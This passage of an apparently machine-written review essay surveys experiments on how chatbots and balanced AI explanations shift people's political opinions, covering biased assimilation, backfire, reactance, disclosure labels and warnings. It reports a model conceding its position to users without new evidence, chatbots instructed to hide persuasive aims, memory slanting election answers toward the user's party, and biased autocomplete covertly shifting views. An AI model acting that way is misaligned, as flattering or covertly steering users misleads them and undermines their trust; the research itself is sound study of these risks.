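| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

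People who talked to a chatbot moved only slightly further than people who read an opposing statement and looked things up, and the differences of 0.12 and 0.18 points were not statistically significant. The paper summarizes this as human opinions barely shifting. People in every group moved by about three-quarters of a point or more, though some of that would be ordinary variation between two answers.

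The model, by contrast, became much less opposed to the user's view. On average, it ended up closer to neutral, without adopting that view. Its position could change even without new evidence. According to Jiang and colleagues, it changed after about 40% of the messages that contained a personal story, almost the same rate as for logical arguments. Users noticed that the disagreement had narrowed but underestimated by how much.

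Such adaptation could matter even when the user's position on the scale stays the same, because someone who believes she has persuaded a neutral expert may leave the conversation surer of her view. An assistant that begins with a balanced account of assisted dying might also become less balanced as it concedes more and more to whichever side the user defends. Jiang and colleagues' model started with an assigned position, so their experiment doesn't show how often this happens to an assistant that starts with none.

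### A small test of three chatbots

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing balance itself in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*. They asked 83 students whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Each student then talked with one of three chatbots built on GPT-3.5. The balanced chatbot answered every point with an argument for the student's view and an argument against it. Of the other two, one always opposed the student's view and one always agreed with it.

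The share of users who changed their stated position was 31% with the balanced chatbot, 59% with the opposing one and 33% with the agreeing one. Only the difference between the balanced and opposing chatbots was statistically significant. The 31% cannot simply be attributed to balance, because a third of users also changed position with the agreeing chatbot, which gave them little reason to. Perhaps about as many would change their answer after thinking about the question on their own for five minutes. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so its results cannot be used to test this or to estimate the chatbots' net influence.

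The chatbots may also have affected how students treated the next person they talked to. Each student then discussed the topic with a research assistant who disagreed with them. Students who had used the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their replies, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. Song and colleagues found that students trusted the opposing chatbot least, even though it changed the most minds.

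### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between these experiments disappears when their results are put on a common scale. The table gives each effect as a share of the full range of its answer scale.

| Experiment | Comparison condition | Effect | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frantzi and colleagues, non-directive | Recording one's own views | 0.37 out of 10 | 3.7% |
| Potter and colleagues | Writing down one's own views | 1.5 to 2.3 out of 100 | 1.5–2.3% |
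| Jiang and colleagues, standard chatbot | Opposing statement and web search | 0.12 out of 4 | 3.0% |

The experiment in which people "barely shifted" produced an estimate about as large as the others, but much less precise. Its plausible range was roughly −5% to 12% of the scale, so it could not have detected an effect of the size that Frantzi and colleagues found. It also measured the difference in how far people moved, regardless of direction, whereas the other two estimates are net shifts. All three effects are small compared with the 8.3 points out of 100 that Hackenburg and colleagues measured when they told models to be as persuasive as possible.

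The choice of comparison group explains some of the remaining difference. Frantzi and colleagues' comparison group recorded their own views, which gave them no new information, so the estimated effect includes everything the other participants learned from the model. Jiang and colleagues' comparison group had a search engine and read an opposing case. Luettgau and colleagues had already found that chatbots and web searches increase political knowledge by similar amounts. An experiment that compares two good sources of information should find little difference between them, even if both change many people's views.

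A model's latent bias is easiest to see when everyone discusses the same question, as in the experiments on feminism and the presidential election. Jiang and colleagues spread their participants over 50 questions and had the model argue against each person's view, so any lean of its own would have pushed some people one way and some the other. The strongest evidence for a common direction therefore comes from two politically charged subjects and a few older models. *DeliberationBench* covers far more topics with newer models, but its main result is a resemblance to deliberative polls, not a consistent lean to the left or right.

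### Memory and the 2026 midterms

Participants in these experiments mostly talked to models that knew nothing about them. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, so someone who has often mentioned her trade union and someone who has often mentioned his church might get different answers to the same question. Princeton researchers measured such differences just before the 2026 midterm elections, and the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives their preliminary results.

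The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Participants used their own accounts to ask about the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote. They asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). The researchers withheld the memory setting from both models.

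ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so some difference in slant would appear even if memory had no effect. The researchers used the difference between two answers without memory as a baseline. The difference between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

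Only 2 of 576 answers to questions asking for advice on how to vote openly gave it. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. A user would have trouble noticing the slant because she sees only her own version of the answer.

The audit measured ChatGPT's answers rather than users' opinions, and a shift of a tenth of a point may have no effect on anyone's vote. If it does have an effect, it could push Democrats and Republicans apart without changing average opinion. The audit may also understate how much ChatGPT adapts, because the model often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. But memory cannot explain why opinions spread out in *DeliberationBench*. Its participants used the researchers' own chat page rather than their personal accounts, so the models had only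 a handful of messages indicating each person's views.

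## When readers of mixed evidence grow further apart

An assistant's memory could push users apart by leading it to give them different answers. But people who read the same text might also move apart if each side judges the evidence for its own view to be stronger than equally good evidence against it. Psychologists call this way of judging evidence biased assimilation.

### The death penalty experiment

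Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, tested the idea on students with firm views about the death penalty, choosing 24 supporters and 24 opponents from 151 Stanford undergraduates they had surveyed. Each student read about two studies the researchers had invented, one with evidence that the death penalty deters murder and the other with evidence against this. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which finding.

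For each study, students read the result and then the details and criticisms. They rated how convincing the study was, wrote a short essay explaining their rating, and estimated how far their own views had changed. The rating and the estimate both used scales from −8 to 8.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated this procedure with 118 people they had recruited online in 2014. Their online appendix gives both sets of results:

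| Average rating | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing the evidence of deterrence was | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| How convincing the evidence against deterrence was | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty after both studies | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

In both years, each side found the study that supported its view more convincing. Each side also said that reading the mixed evidence had strengthened its view.

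Biased assimilation is sometimes reasonable. Someone who knows of ten good studies has some reason to doubt an eleventh that contradicts them. A low rating also doesn't prove that the evidence had no effect, since people can find flaws in a study and still become a little less sure of their view.

### Reported change and measured change

Asking people how much their views have changed can give different results from asking for their views before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found that supporters and opponents of the death penalty again reported moving apart. But according to Guess and Coppock's appendix, no replication has found polarization by comparing people's answers before and after they read the evidence. One likely reason is that people don't remember exactly where they stood. A student who has just written an essay defending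 her view may feel that it has grown stronger, even if she would give the same rating as before.

In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded that polarization after reading mixed evidence is real but infrequent. They distinguished people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who started neutral and ended with a moderate opinion. They thought the second change was better described as "articulating a position". They also had evidence that thinking about the topic produced these changes, whether or not people read anything new. If so, some users who move apart after a balanced answer would also have moved apart after thinking about the question on their own.

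Before-and-after ratings also have a weakness, because people with the firmest views often start near the end of the scale, with little or no room to become more extreme. A finding of no polarization is therefore less convincing if most participants began at 1 or 7 on a seven-point scale.

The 1979 experiment also had no comparison group. Every student read the same mixture of evidence, so the researchers could not isolate its effect. Guess and Coppock fixed this by making their replication part of a larger experiment with 686 people, according to the corrected count in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. They randomly assigned participants to read two studies supporting deterrence, two opposing it, two inconclusive ones, or some mixture.

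People who read two studies in favour of deterrence ended up believing in it about one point more, on a seven-point scale, than people who read two against it. This difference was nearly the same among supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty itself changed less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. The evidence for any change among opponents was weak.

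The comparison closest to a balanced explanation is between people who read one study on each side and people who read two inconclusive studies. In Guess and Coppock's statistical model, the mixed pair raised belief in deterrence by 0.28 points among death penalty supporters and 0.30 among opponents, so both sides moved the same way, though only the opponents' change was statistically significant. Two inconclusive studies are mild evidence that the death penalty makes no difference, so part of the gap may come from those studies lowering their readers' belief in deterrence.

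### What an average can hide

Net influence alone would not reveal the kind of polarization that Lord and colleagues described. Suppose half of an assistant's users oppose assisted dying and rate it 3 on a ten-point scale, while the other half support it and rate it 7. After a balanced answer, opponents move to 2.5 and supporters to 7.5. The average is still 5, so net influence is zero, but the gap between the two groups has grown from 4 points to 5.

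If the groups differ in size, the same movement can look like a small shift shared by both groups. With 60% supporters and 40% opponents, the average would rise from 5.4 to 5.5, and a researcher who looked only at averages might conclude that the answer had slightly favoured legalisation.

Researchers can check for this by measuring the gap between groups or the standard deviation of all the ratings. In the example with equal groups, the standard deviation rises from 2 to 2.5. But it also rises if everyone moves the same way and those who were already keen move furthest, so a rise doesn't prove that people moved in opposite directions. Either pattern could explain the slightly wider spread of opinions in *DeliberationBench*.

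Another of Guess and Coppock's experiments shows how hard such results can be to interpret. They had 1,169 people each watch two short videos. Some saw two videos on the same side of the US minimum wage debate, some saw one on each side, and a comparison group saw videos about routine state rules. One of the four pairs with a video on each side, featuring the two older speakers, produced significantly more varied opinions than the comparison videos.

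All three groups of viewers moved in the same direction on one question. After seeing both sides, they wanted a higher minimum wage than similar people in the comparison group did. The difference was $0.60 an hour among opponents of a rise, $0.46 among moderates and $0.49 among supporters. But they were no more likely to favour raising it. Some of the videos mentioned specific wages, and those numbers may have influenced the amounts people wrote down without changing their opinion of the policy.

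### The backfire effect

The backfire effect is the idea that evidence can push people away from the view it supports, which is a stronger claim than biased assimilation. The term became popular after a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) looks back at that paper and how people interpreted it.

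In 2005 and 2006, Nyhan and Reifler ran five experiments with students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read realistic news articles in which a politician made a doubtful claim about a subject such as the Iraq war, and some versions included a correction. In two of the experiments, but not the other three, the correction increased belief in the claim among the students most inclined to accept it. Journalists and others cited their paper as showing that corrections generally increase belief in false claims, but Nyhan says the results never supported that conclusion.

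Later experiments mostly failed to find the effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and could not reproduce it, as Velez and Liu (2024) recount in *Confronting Core Issues*. Nyhan and Reifler reported in two studies that corrections made hesitant people less willing to be vaccinated, but another researcher who repeated one of the studies did not find this backfire.

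Some apparent backfires may come from unreliable questions. *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2021) compared survey items and found that how consistently people answered an item was closely related to how often backfires appeared on it. If many people give a different answer each time, some will by chance seem to have moved away from a correction.

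Guess and Coppock looked for backfire on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. Of their 24 estimates, 23 went in the direction of the information, and 11 of the 24 were statistically significant. The same people answered more than one question, so the estimates are not independent and the count of 23 out of 24 overstates the strength of the evidence. On gun control, most effects were close to zero. That experiment took place within weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando, when a backlash seemed especially likely, but many people had probably already heard the arguments.

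Nyhan now thinks false beliefs survive mainly for other reasons. The effects of corrections fade, politicians and media outlets keep repeating the false claims, and people who believe those claims seldom see the corrections. Before the 2016 US election, only 3% of people who read a dubious article that fact-checkers had examined also read the fact-check. People may also accept a correction but keep their opinion, for instance by changing whom they blame.

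These experiments mostly tested information that points one way, so they say little about how people combine facts that point in different directions.

### Parallel persuasion

Coppock (2021) went on to analyse many more experiments, and argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that when opposed groups read the same facts or arguments, their views usually move in the same direction and by similar amounts. They still disagree afterwards, because they started far apart. The typical effect of an article or video is small, around five percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation.

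A text can widen disagreement even when it persuades both sides. One example is a newspaper column by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, a single rate of income tax. Among 860 people recruited online, reading it raised support on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, such as journalists and congressional staff, it raised support by 0.52 and 0.29 points respectively. Coppock emphasises that both parties moved in the same direction. But in the online sample, Republicans already supported the idea more and moved about twice as far, so the gap between the parties grew by about 0.6 points.

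Coppock distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, from a weak one, that it never backfires. The strong version is certainly false, as the flat-tax result shows. One sound experiment could also refute the weak version by finding that information moved one group towards its conclusion and another group away from it, compared with similar people who had not read it. This would show that the information backfired for at least one person in the second group. But information can also backfire for some members of a group whose average moves towards the conclusion, so group averages can't prove the weak version.

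By this definition, a balanced explanation as a whole cannot backfire, since it doesn't point in one direction, but it could still move readers' opinions further apart. Suppose the argument for assisted dying raises support by 2 points among supporters and 1 point among opponents, while the argument against lowers it by 1 point among supporters and 2 among opponents. Neither argument has backfired, but after reading both, supporters are a point more favourable and opponents a point less. Biased assimilation could therefore polarize readers of a balanced answer even if Coppock is right that backfire is rare.

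The death penalty experiment allows a rough test of this. The table gives the average effect of each additional study on belief in deterrence, on the seven-point scale.

| | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study with evidence of deterrence | +0.12 | +0.31 |
| Study with evidence against | −0.36 | −0.20 |

Each group responded more to the evidence against its own view, the reverse of what biased assimilation predicts. The differences are modest compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, and they may partly reflect that people near one end of a scale have more room to move towards the other. But the pattern fits the novelty account. If the pattern holds more generally, reading both sides should bring people slightly closer together.

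Coppock makes an exception for group cues, which are statements about who supports what. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less. An obvious way for an AI assistant to organise a balanced answer is to say what each party thinks, but these labels could divide readers whom the arguments alone would have moved in the same direction. Party labels don't necessarily cancel the effect of the arguments, though. Velez and Liu cite an experiment in which messages remained about as persuasive when people learned that their own party's leader, Joe Biden or Donald Trump, disagreed.

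### The issues people care about most

Defenders of the older research object that experiments on topics chosen by researchers may not stir people's emotions. In 2006, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge showed students a balanced set of passionate arguments from interest groups about affirmative action and gun control. Many students who already had strong views ended up with stronger ones. Taber and Lodge thought that studies with milder material had failed to provoke the emotions that make people defend their opinions.

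Velez and Liu answered this objection by asking people to describe the issues that mattered most to them. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, then wrote survey questions and arguments about each person's issue. They also encouraged participants to defend their side, which should have made polarization more likely.

In the first two experiments, participants read brief arguments for and against their position. Their attitudes did not become more extreme in either. Participants became slightly less certain in one experiment, and their certainty did not measurably change in the other. In a third experiment, participants read a paragraph-long argument against their view, and their attitudes became a little more moderate.

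Polarization appeared only when the model harshly attacked people's positions. In the final two experiments, these attacks made attitudes more extreme. The last experiment also included a calmer counterargument, which did not have this effect.

A balanced answer from an assistant is much more like the calm mixture than the attacks. The experiments suggest that caring deeply about an issue is not enough to make people polarize after reading both sides. They also make earlier research weaker evidence about AI, because the students in Taber and Lodge's study read impassioned campaign material, while an assistant would normally present the same points in neutral language.

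### Chatbots and defence spending

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did report frequent backfires. In the study, 336 Americans rated how much the government should spend on defence, from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase). They then exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots and answered again. One chatbot argued for lower spending and another for higher spending, both appealing to the value of careful public finance. The third had instructions to stay neutral and ask balanced questions.

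| Chatbot | Average change | Conservatives who raised / lowered their rating | Liberals who raised / lowered their rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| For lower spending | −0.44 | 12 / 8 (of 35) | 5 / 16 (of 46) |
| Neutral | −0.25 | 9 / 6 (of 35) | 9 / 9 (of 68) |
| For higher spending | +0.18 | 16 / 4 (of 33) | 23 / 7 (of 62) |

Wise and colleagues conclude that framing an issue in terms of values is enough to change people's choices. But both one-sided chatbots also had instructions to persuade, so the experiment can't separate the effect of framing from that of ordinary argument. The effect of the chatbot favoring lower spending also didn't differ significantly from that of the neutral one (p = 0.41).

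The evidence of backfire is weak. Wise and colleagues point to the 12 conservatives who wanted more defence spending after talking to the chatbot that argued for less. But 9 of the 35 conservatives who used the neutral chatbot also raised their rating, a difference of only three people. The researchers also count 32 liberals as cases of backfire after talking to the chatbot that argued for more spending, but these appear to be the 32 who left their rating unchanged. Only 7 of the 62 liberals who used that chatbot, or 11%, lowered their rating, compared with 13% of liberals who used the neutral one.

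Some liberals had already chosen the bottom of the scale, so their ratings could not fall further, and many argued angrily with the chatbot. They may have become surer of their opinion, which the ratings would not show. The study also excluded 178 of the 514 people it recruited, including those who did not finish. If people who disliked their chatbot were more likely to quit, the results would understate resistance to it.

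The neutral chatbot is the most relevant to balanced explanations, but the average change in its users' ratings is hard to interpret. Across conservatives, moderates and liberals, 24 users raised their rating and 17 lowered it, yet the average rating fell by 0.25. Both can be true only if those who lowered their rating did so by more than three points on average, which seems a lot for a neutral conversation. The experiment also had no comparison group that talked about something else, so even an accurate average would not measure the chatbot's net influence.

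### Less certain, or just slightly moved

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment that measured how sure people were of their political views. Its 1,968 participants talked with GPT-4 about issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy. The model was instructed to either strengthen or weaken each person's view, while a comparison group had a conversation that wasn't about politics.

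The political conversations made people less confident in their beliefs, and the effect lasted up to 21 days. The experiment found no evidence that AI could make people more confident. This difference may be partly because people who were already very sure had little room to become surer. The result still counts against the worry that an assistant will entrench its users' opinions just by discussing them, since even conversations meant to strengthen those opinions failed to do so.

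The model had a goal in these conversations, so they were not balanced explanations. A fair account of the opposing case might have some of the same effect as a deliberate attempt to weaken someone's view, because it also gives reasons for doubt. But a balanced explanation includes reasons for the person's view too, and Velez and Liu's mixed arguments reduced certainty in only one experiment, by a modest amount. Someone with no opinion could even become more certain after reading both sides, as did the undecided people in Kuhn and Lao's research who formed an opinion.

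A balanced explanation will therefore most likely shift readers' opinions slightly in the same direction, which depends on the topic and on what readers already know. Readers may plausibly also become somewhat less certain, and both can happen together, but few experiments have measured certainty after a two-sided text. When the answer is calm and everyone reads the same one, readers are less likely to grow further apart than to shift together or lose certainty. Divergence becomes more likely if the answer attaches party labels to the arguments or attacks one side, or if readers feel pressured and resist what they see as a threat to their freedom to decide, a response called reactance.

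## How trust, warnings and resistance to pressure change the effect

People often resist when they notice someone trying to change their minds. A balanced explanation gives them little reason to resist, because the assistant doesn't recommend a conclusion. The same facts may therefore have more influence in a balanced answer than in a one-sided argument.

### Why people resist persuasion

The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance in 1966. He argued that people believe they are free to do and think certain things, and often want to restore one of these freedoms when something threatens it. They may do what someone has forbidden or turn against the person pressing them, as Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues explain in *Don't Tread on Me* (2026). An attempt to persuade can be such a threat, and people tend to oppose a position more when they think the speaker is set on persuading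 them.

Brehm thought that researchers could not measure reactance directly, but in 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed measuring it as a combination of anger and negative thoughts. Researchers who use their approach ask people how irritated or angry a message made them and how unfavourable their thoughts about it were. They ask separately whether the message threatened people's freedom. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, for instance, viewers rated statements such as "The message tried to pressure me."

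Controlling words such as "must" and "should" provoke more reactance than softer ones such as "perhaps". *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combines 33 studies and reports a correlation of 0.20 between freedom-threatening language and reactance, equivalent to a d of about 0.4. Threatening language was also correlated with anger (r = 0.21), and angrier people were less persuaded (r = −0.23). Multiplying these two correlations gives about −0.05, which suggests that the anger caused by threatening language makes a message only slightly less persuasive. This calculation is rough, partly because people may be angry with a message because they already disagree with it.

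In 1994, Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed a related idea, persuasion knowledge, to explain how consumers respond to advertising. People gradually learn how advertisers and salespeople work, and they use this knowledge when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. They can do so without feeling angry or thinking their freedom is at risk. For example, a shopper who realises that a friendly salesman earns commission may trust his advice less.

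Both theories require people to notice that someone is trying to influence them. A reader who asks about assisted dying and gets both sides sees no recommendation and no sign of a campaign. If Oregon's safeguards make her more favourable to legalisation, she will probably feel that she reached that conclusion herself. She might have questioned the same safeguards in a leaflet from a pro-legalisation group. She is just as unguarded when she reads the case against, so the theories predict only that she will be less resistant to points that are new to her, not which way a balanced answer will move her.

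### Mentioning objections and answering them

Two-sided messages, which argue for one side but also bring up the other, are on average no more persuasive than one-sided messages. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, analysed 107 comparisons with 20,111 participants and found an average correlation of −0.002 between using a two-sided message and persuading people. The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.28 to 0.27.

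The effect depends partly on how a message handles opposing arguments, because an unanswered objection gives the audience a reason to disagree. Meta-analyses by Mike Allen in 1991 and Daniel O'Keefe in 1999 both found that two-sided messages tend to be more persuasive than one-sided ones if they refute the opposing arguments, and less persuasive if they only mention them.

A balanced explanation doesn't argue for a conclusion, so these results don't apply to it directly. But an answer can unintentionally refute only one side's arguments. For example, an answer about assisted dying might respond to the fear that patients will be pressured by describing Oregon's safeguards, but not include a reply to the argument from personal choice. It would then have the same structure as a refutational message for legalisation, but unlike with an advertisement, readers would have little reason to suspect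 that anyone wants to persuade them. To avoid this, the assistant could include the best reply to each side's main argument, or leave out replies altogether.

### Attacks on an assistant's neutrality

If seeming neutral makes an assistant more influential, telling people that it is biased should make it less so. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans. Each held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The participants had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

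Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources that sided with the other party. A stronger version of this message also suggested that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had ties to that party. In this version, Democrats saw a photograph of Altman with Donald Trump, and Republicans saw one of him with Nancy Pelosi.

Among people who saw no message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder message and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the messages cut persuasion by 23% and 28%. The stronger message also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34% to 22%. A third message mentioned bias without saying whom it favoured. It reduced persuasion less than either of the first two, which both alleged bias towards the other party.

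Participants who saw the stronger message kept paying attention. They wrote and argued back more, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found little sign that these participants were more dismissive of the model's responses.

Suspicion protects people from a slanted assistant, but in this experiment it also made them less willing to accept what most economists think. It could also give an assistant a politically slanted overall influence even when its answers aren't slanted. Suppose an answer would otherwise move everyone by 10 points, but Republicans believe the assistant is against them. If their shift were 28% smaller, they would move 7.2 points while Democrats moved 10. The reduction might be smaller for a balanced answer, since a suspicious reader would at least find her own side's case in it.

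### Labels and hidden instructions

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required developers to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such disclosure makes people harder to persuade. In the week before the rule took effect, they had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot instructed to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

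| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label saying "AI-generated" | 13.1 |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label added almost no information, because at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. The instructions did add information, and people who saw them argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, felt colder towards the chatbot and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. But their anger rose by only 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant, and anger stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. People resisted with little anger, which fits persuasion knowledge better than reactance.

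It is unclear which part of the disclosure mattered. All the participants talked to the chatbot during outreach by a campaign promoting the policy, so even those who saw no label had some reason to expect persuasion. The instructions also revealed the chatbot's method and its orders to hide its goal, and the hiding may have bothered people most. In Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories, just telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference. The topics may also matter, since evidence can settle a question about the moon landings more easily than one about policy.

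### What an assistant with no hidden goal could disclose

An ordinary assistant explaining assisted dying could truthfully say that it has no secret instructions to persuade anyone, but saying so might make readers less guarded and increase its influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to earlier research in which a disclosure changed people's responses only when it revealed an intention they hadn't already recognised. By the same logic, an assistant should tell readers about the choices behind its explanation that they cannot see.

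For example, the assistant could say that it left out religious arguments, or that it described Oregon's law but not Canada's. If a company has built a product on the model and restricted what the model may discuss, the assistant could mention that too. A developer who had measured the answer's net influence could report that it moves readers an average of three points towards legalisation.

A figure like that could mislead people as well as inform them. Someone who changed her mind because she learned about the safeguards has a good reason for her new view, but she might abandon it when she hears that the answer tends to move people. Naming a missing argument is safer, because she can look it up and judge it for herself. The experiments on disclosure used chatbots that argued for one side, and they did not test these suggestions.

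### Writing with a biased assistant

Warnings have worked less well when people write with an AI than when they talk to one. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) reported the first large experiment of this kind in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that suggested text for one side. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards moved towards that side.

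Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). In their first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. While some of them typed, an assistant built on GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests, which they could accept with the tab key. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that these people ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. The shift appeared even among the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing and shifted less, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect.

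Roughly three-quarters of users called the slanted suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Developers therefore can't assume an answer is balanced just because users think it is.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms or voting rights for felons. The assistant's suggestions were liberal on two of these topics and conservative on the other two. The researchers told some people before they wrote, and others straight afterwards, that the assistant was biased. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that neither warning reduced the shift in opinions.

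Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the cause, but offered several possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. The assistant's arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards. Each of these could happen without the writer feeling that anyone was trying to persuade her.

### Why some warnings work

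Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had more success with a warning a few sentences long. They told people that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may emphasise one side, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, participants then talked to a model that tried to change their views. They discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second.

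Across both experiments, warnings reduced the shift by 48%. The general warning's effect was modest in absolute terms, at 1.8 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. Also telling some participants in the second experiment which side the model would take made no detectable difference. Trust in generative AI as a whole fell by less than a point, which was not statistically significant.

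The most obvious difference between these experiments and the ones on writing is what people were doing. In a chat, the model's arguments are separate from the user's own, so she can dispute them. Warned participants argued back more in the experiments by DiGiuseppe and Robison and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. Someone writing an essay sees suggestions in the middle of her own sentences and may build them into her own case, so she no longer has a separate argument to dispute.

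The content of the warnings may matter too. Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned motives, while the writers were told that their assistant was biased. In an experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, 299 Americans talked to a neutral, liberal or conservative chatbot. *Just a few chats with a biased AI* (Petrova, 2025) reports that about half of those who used a slanted one recognised its bias, but they shifted just as much as those who didn't. However, Fisher and colleagues asked about bias only at the end, so some people may have noticed it after changing their minds. Telling people about bias beforehand did help in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, where the bias supposedly favoured their political opponents. A warning may need to give people a reason to distrust the source, such as a hidden motive or a link to the other party.

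Chance could account for some of the difference. The second writing experiment divided about 1,100 people among several conditions and four topics, so it could have missed a modest benefit. To avoid seeming gullible, warned participants in the chat experiments may also have under-reported how far their views had moved. Researchers could give the same warning to people who write with an AI and people who chat with one, to separate the effect of the activity from that of the warning's wording.

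A general warning could do harm as well as good when the assistant is balanced. If it made readers discount everything in an answer by half, it would halve the answer's net influence but also make them less willing to accept accurate facts. Orchinik and Rand tested only models that were trying to persuade, so their experiments don't show whether warned readers can tell a slanted answer from a fair one.

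### Trust among conspiracy believers

People who distrust most sources may come to trust one that offers several viewpoints. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that offered summaries of eight news articles on climate change. Four articles gave mainstream views, and four opposed climate action or alleged a secret agenda. Participants had to read at least four summaries and then rated how much they trusted the chatbot.

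In the first study, 84 people with strong beliefs in conspiracy theories gave it an average of 5.48 out of 7, compared with 4.39 among 93 people with weak ones. Dubey and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They found the same pattern in a second study of 58 people, whom they selected for their beliefs about climate conspiracies. One possible reason is that conspiracy believers rarely see their views presented alongside mainstream ones, so they took seeing both together as a sign of fairness.

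However, balance may not have been the cause. The researchers didn't test a one-sided chatbot, and they told everyone in advance that chatbots like theirs offer a balanced selection. In the first study, the conspiracy believers also tended to be much younger than the other participants, and age might affect how much people trust chatbots. The two groups did not differ in whether they thought humans cause global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have challenged the believers much.

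The studies also measured trust, not changes of opinion. More trust does not necessarily mean more influence, since the chatbot that students trusted least in Song and colleagues' study changed the most minds. Dolan (2026) reports in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* that Dubey warned in an interview that giving fringe claims the same weight as scientific consensus could make misinformation seem legitimate. This false balance might mislead readers and could also be why some of them trust the source.

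### Refusals and lectures

An assistant can also try to stay neutral by refusing to discuss a subject. In *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"* (2024), Joel Wester and colleagues compared several ways for a model to refuse a request. People found brief, unexplained refusals more frustrating and less useful than the alternatives, and generally liked refusals that redirected the conversation. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Mingqian Zheng and colleagues had 480 people judge replies to potentially harmful requests. Replies that gave general information but no actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals.

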